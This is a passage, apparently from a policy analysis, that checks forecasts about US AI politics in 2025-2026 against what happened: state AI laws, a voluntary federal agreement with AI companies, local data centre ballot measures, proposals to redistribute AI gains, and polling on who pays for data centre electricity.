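| Senate vote on state laws, July 2025 | None; it left states free to choose | Some, through worries about children and musicians |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, late 2025 | Careful oversight | Little that was visible |
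| Trump's agreement with AI companies, September 2026 | A voluntary form of oversight | Possibly some, after public alarm about AI agents |
| Local data centre votes, November 2026 | Some backlash and some matched to local risks | Direct |
| California's lawsuit, November 2026 | Depends on the remedy | Unclear |

Legislators and experts wrote the two state laws while AI was a minor issue. When the public became more alarmed in 2026, the federal government responded with voluntary measures. The forecast of careful oversight was therefore right that such laws would pass, but its explanation, that worried voters would demand them, is doubtful.

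The forecast of backlash was most accurate about the data centre votes, which organised and often angry people won almost everywhere. But only 18 of the 47 measures in Lundry's count were bans, and ten others were advisory. A ban on data centres above a certain power use may also be a reasonable response if a town's grid can't cope. These voters blocked data centres rather than AI itself, and many of them probably still use AI. Very few people carried out the violent attacks of April 2026, and the attacks led to none of these measures.

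Redistribution has produced more campaign promises than laws. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that Ruddock says could cost $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told her that rural Texans blamed the same politicians for closing their schools and for giving billions to data centres. Politicians have offered workers less. In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI, but their proposal would not compensate anyone. A year later, Mamo admitted that he didn't think there was yet a "robust policy response" to workers' fears.

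Voters can support a financial remedy when offered one. In Perry, Ohio, a measure requiring any very large data centre that wants a tax break to post a bond first passed with 87% of the vote, more than the average for any kind of ban. In the Searchlight Institute poll, 71% thought the companies should pay for the electricity their data centres use, while 7% would spread the cost across all customers.
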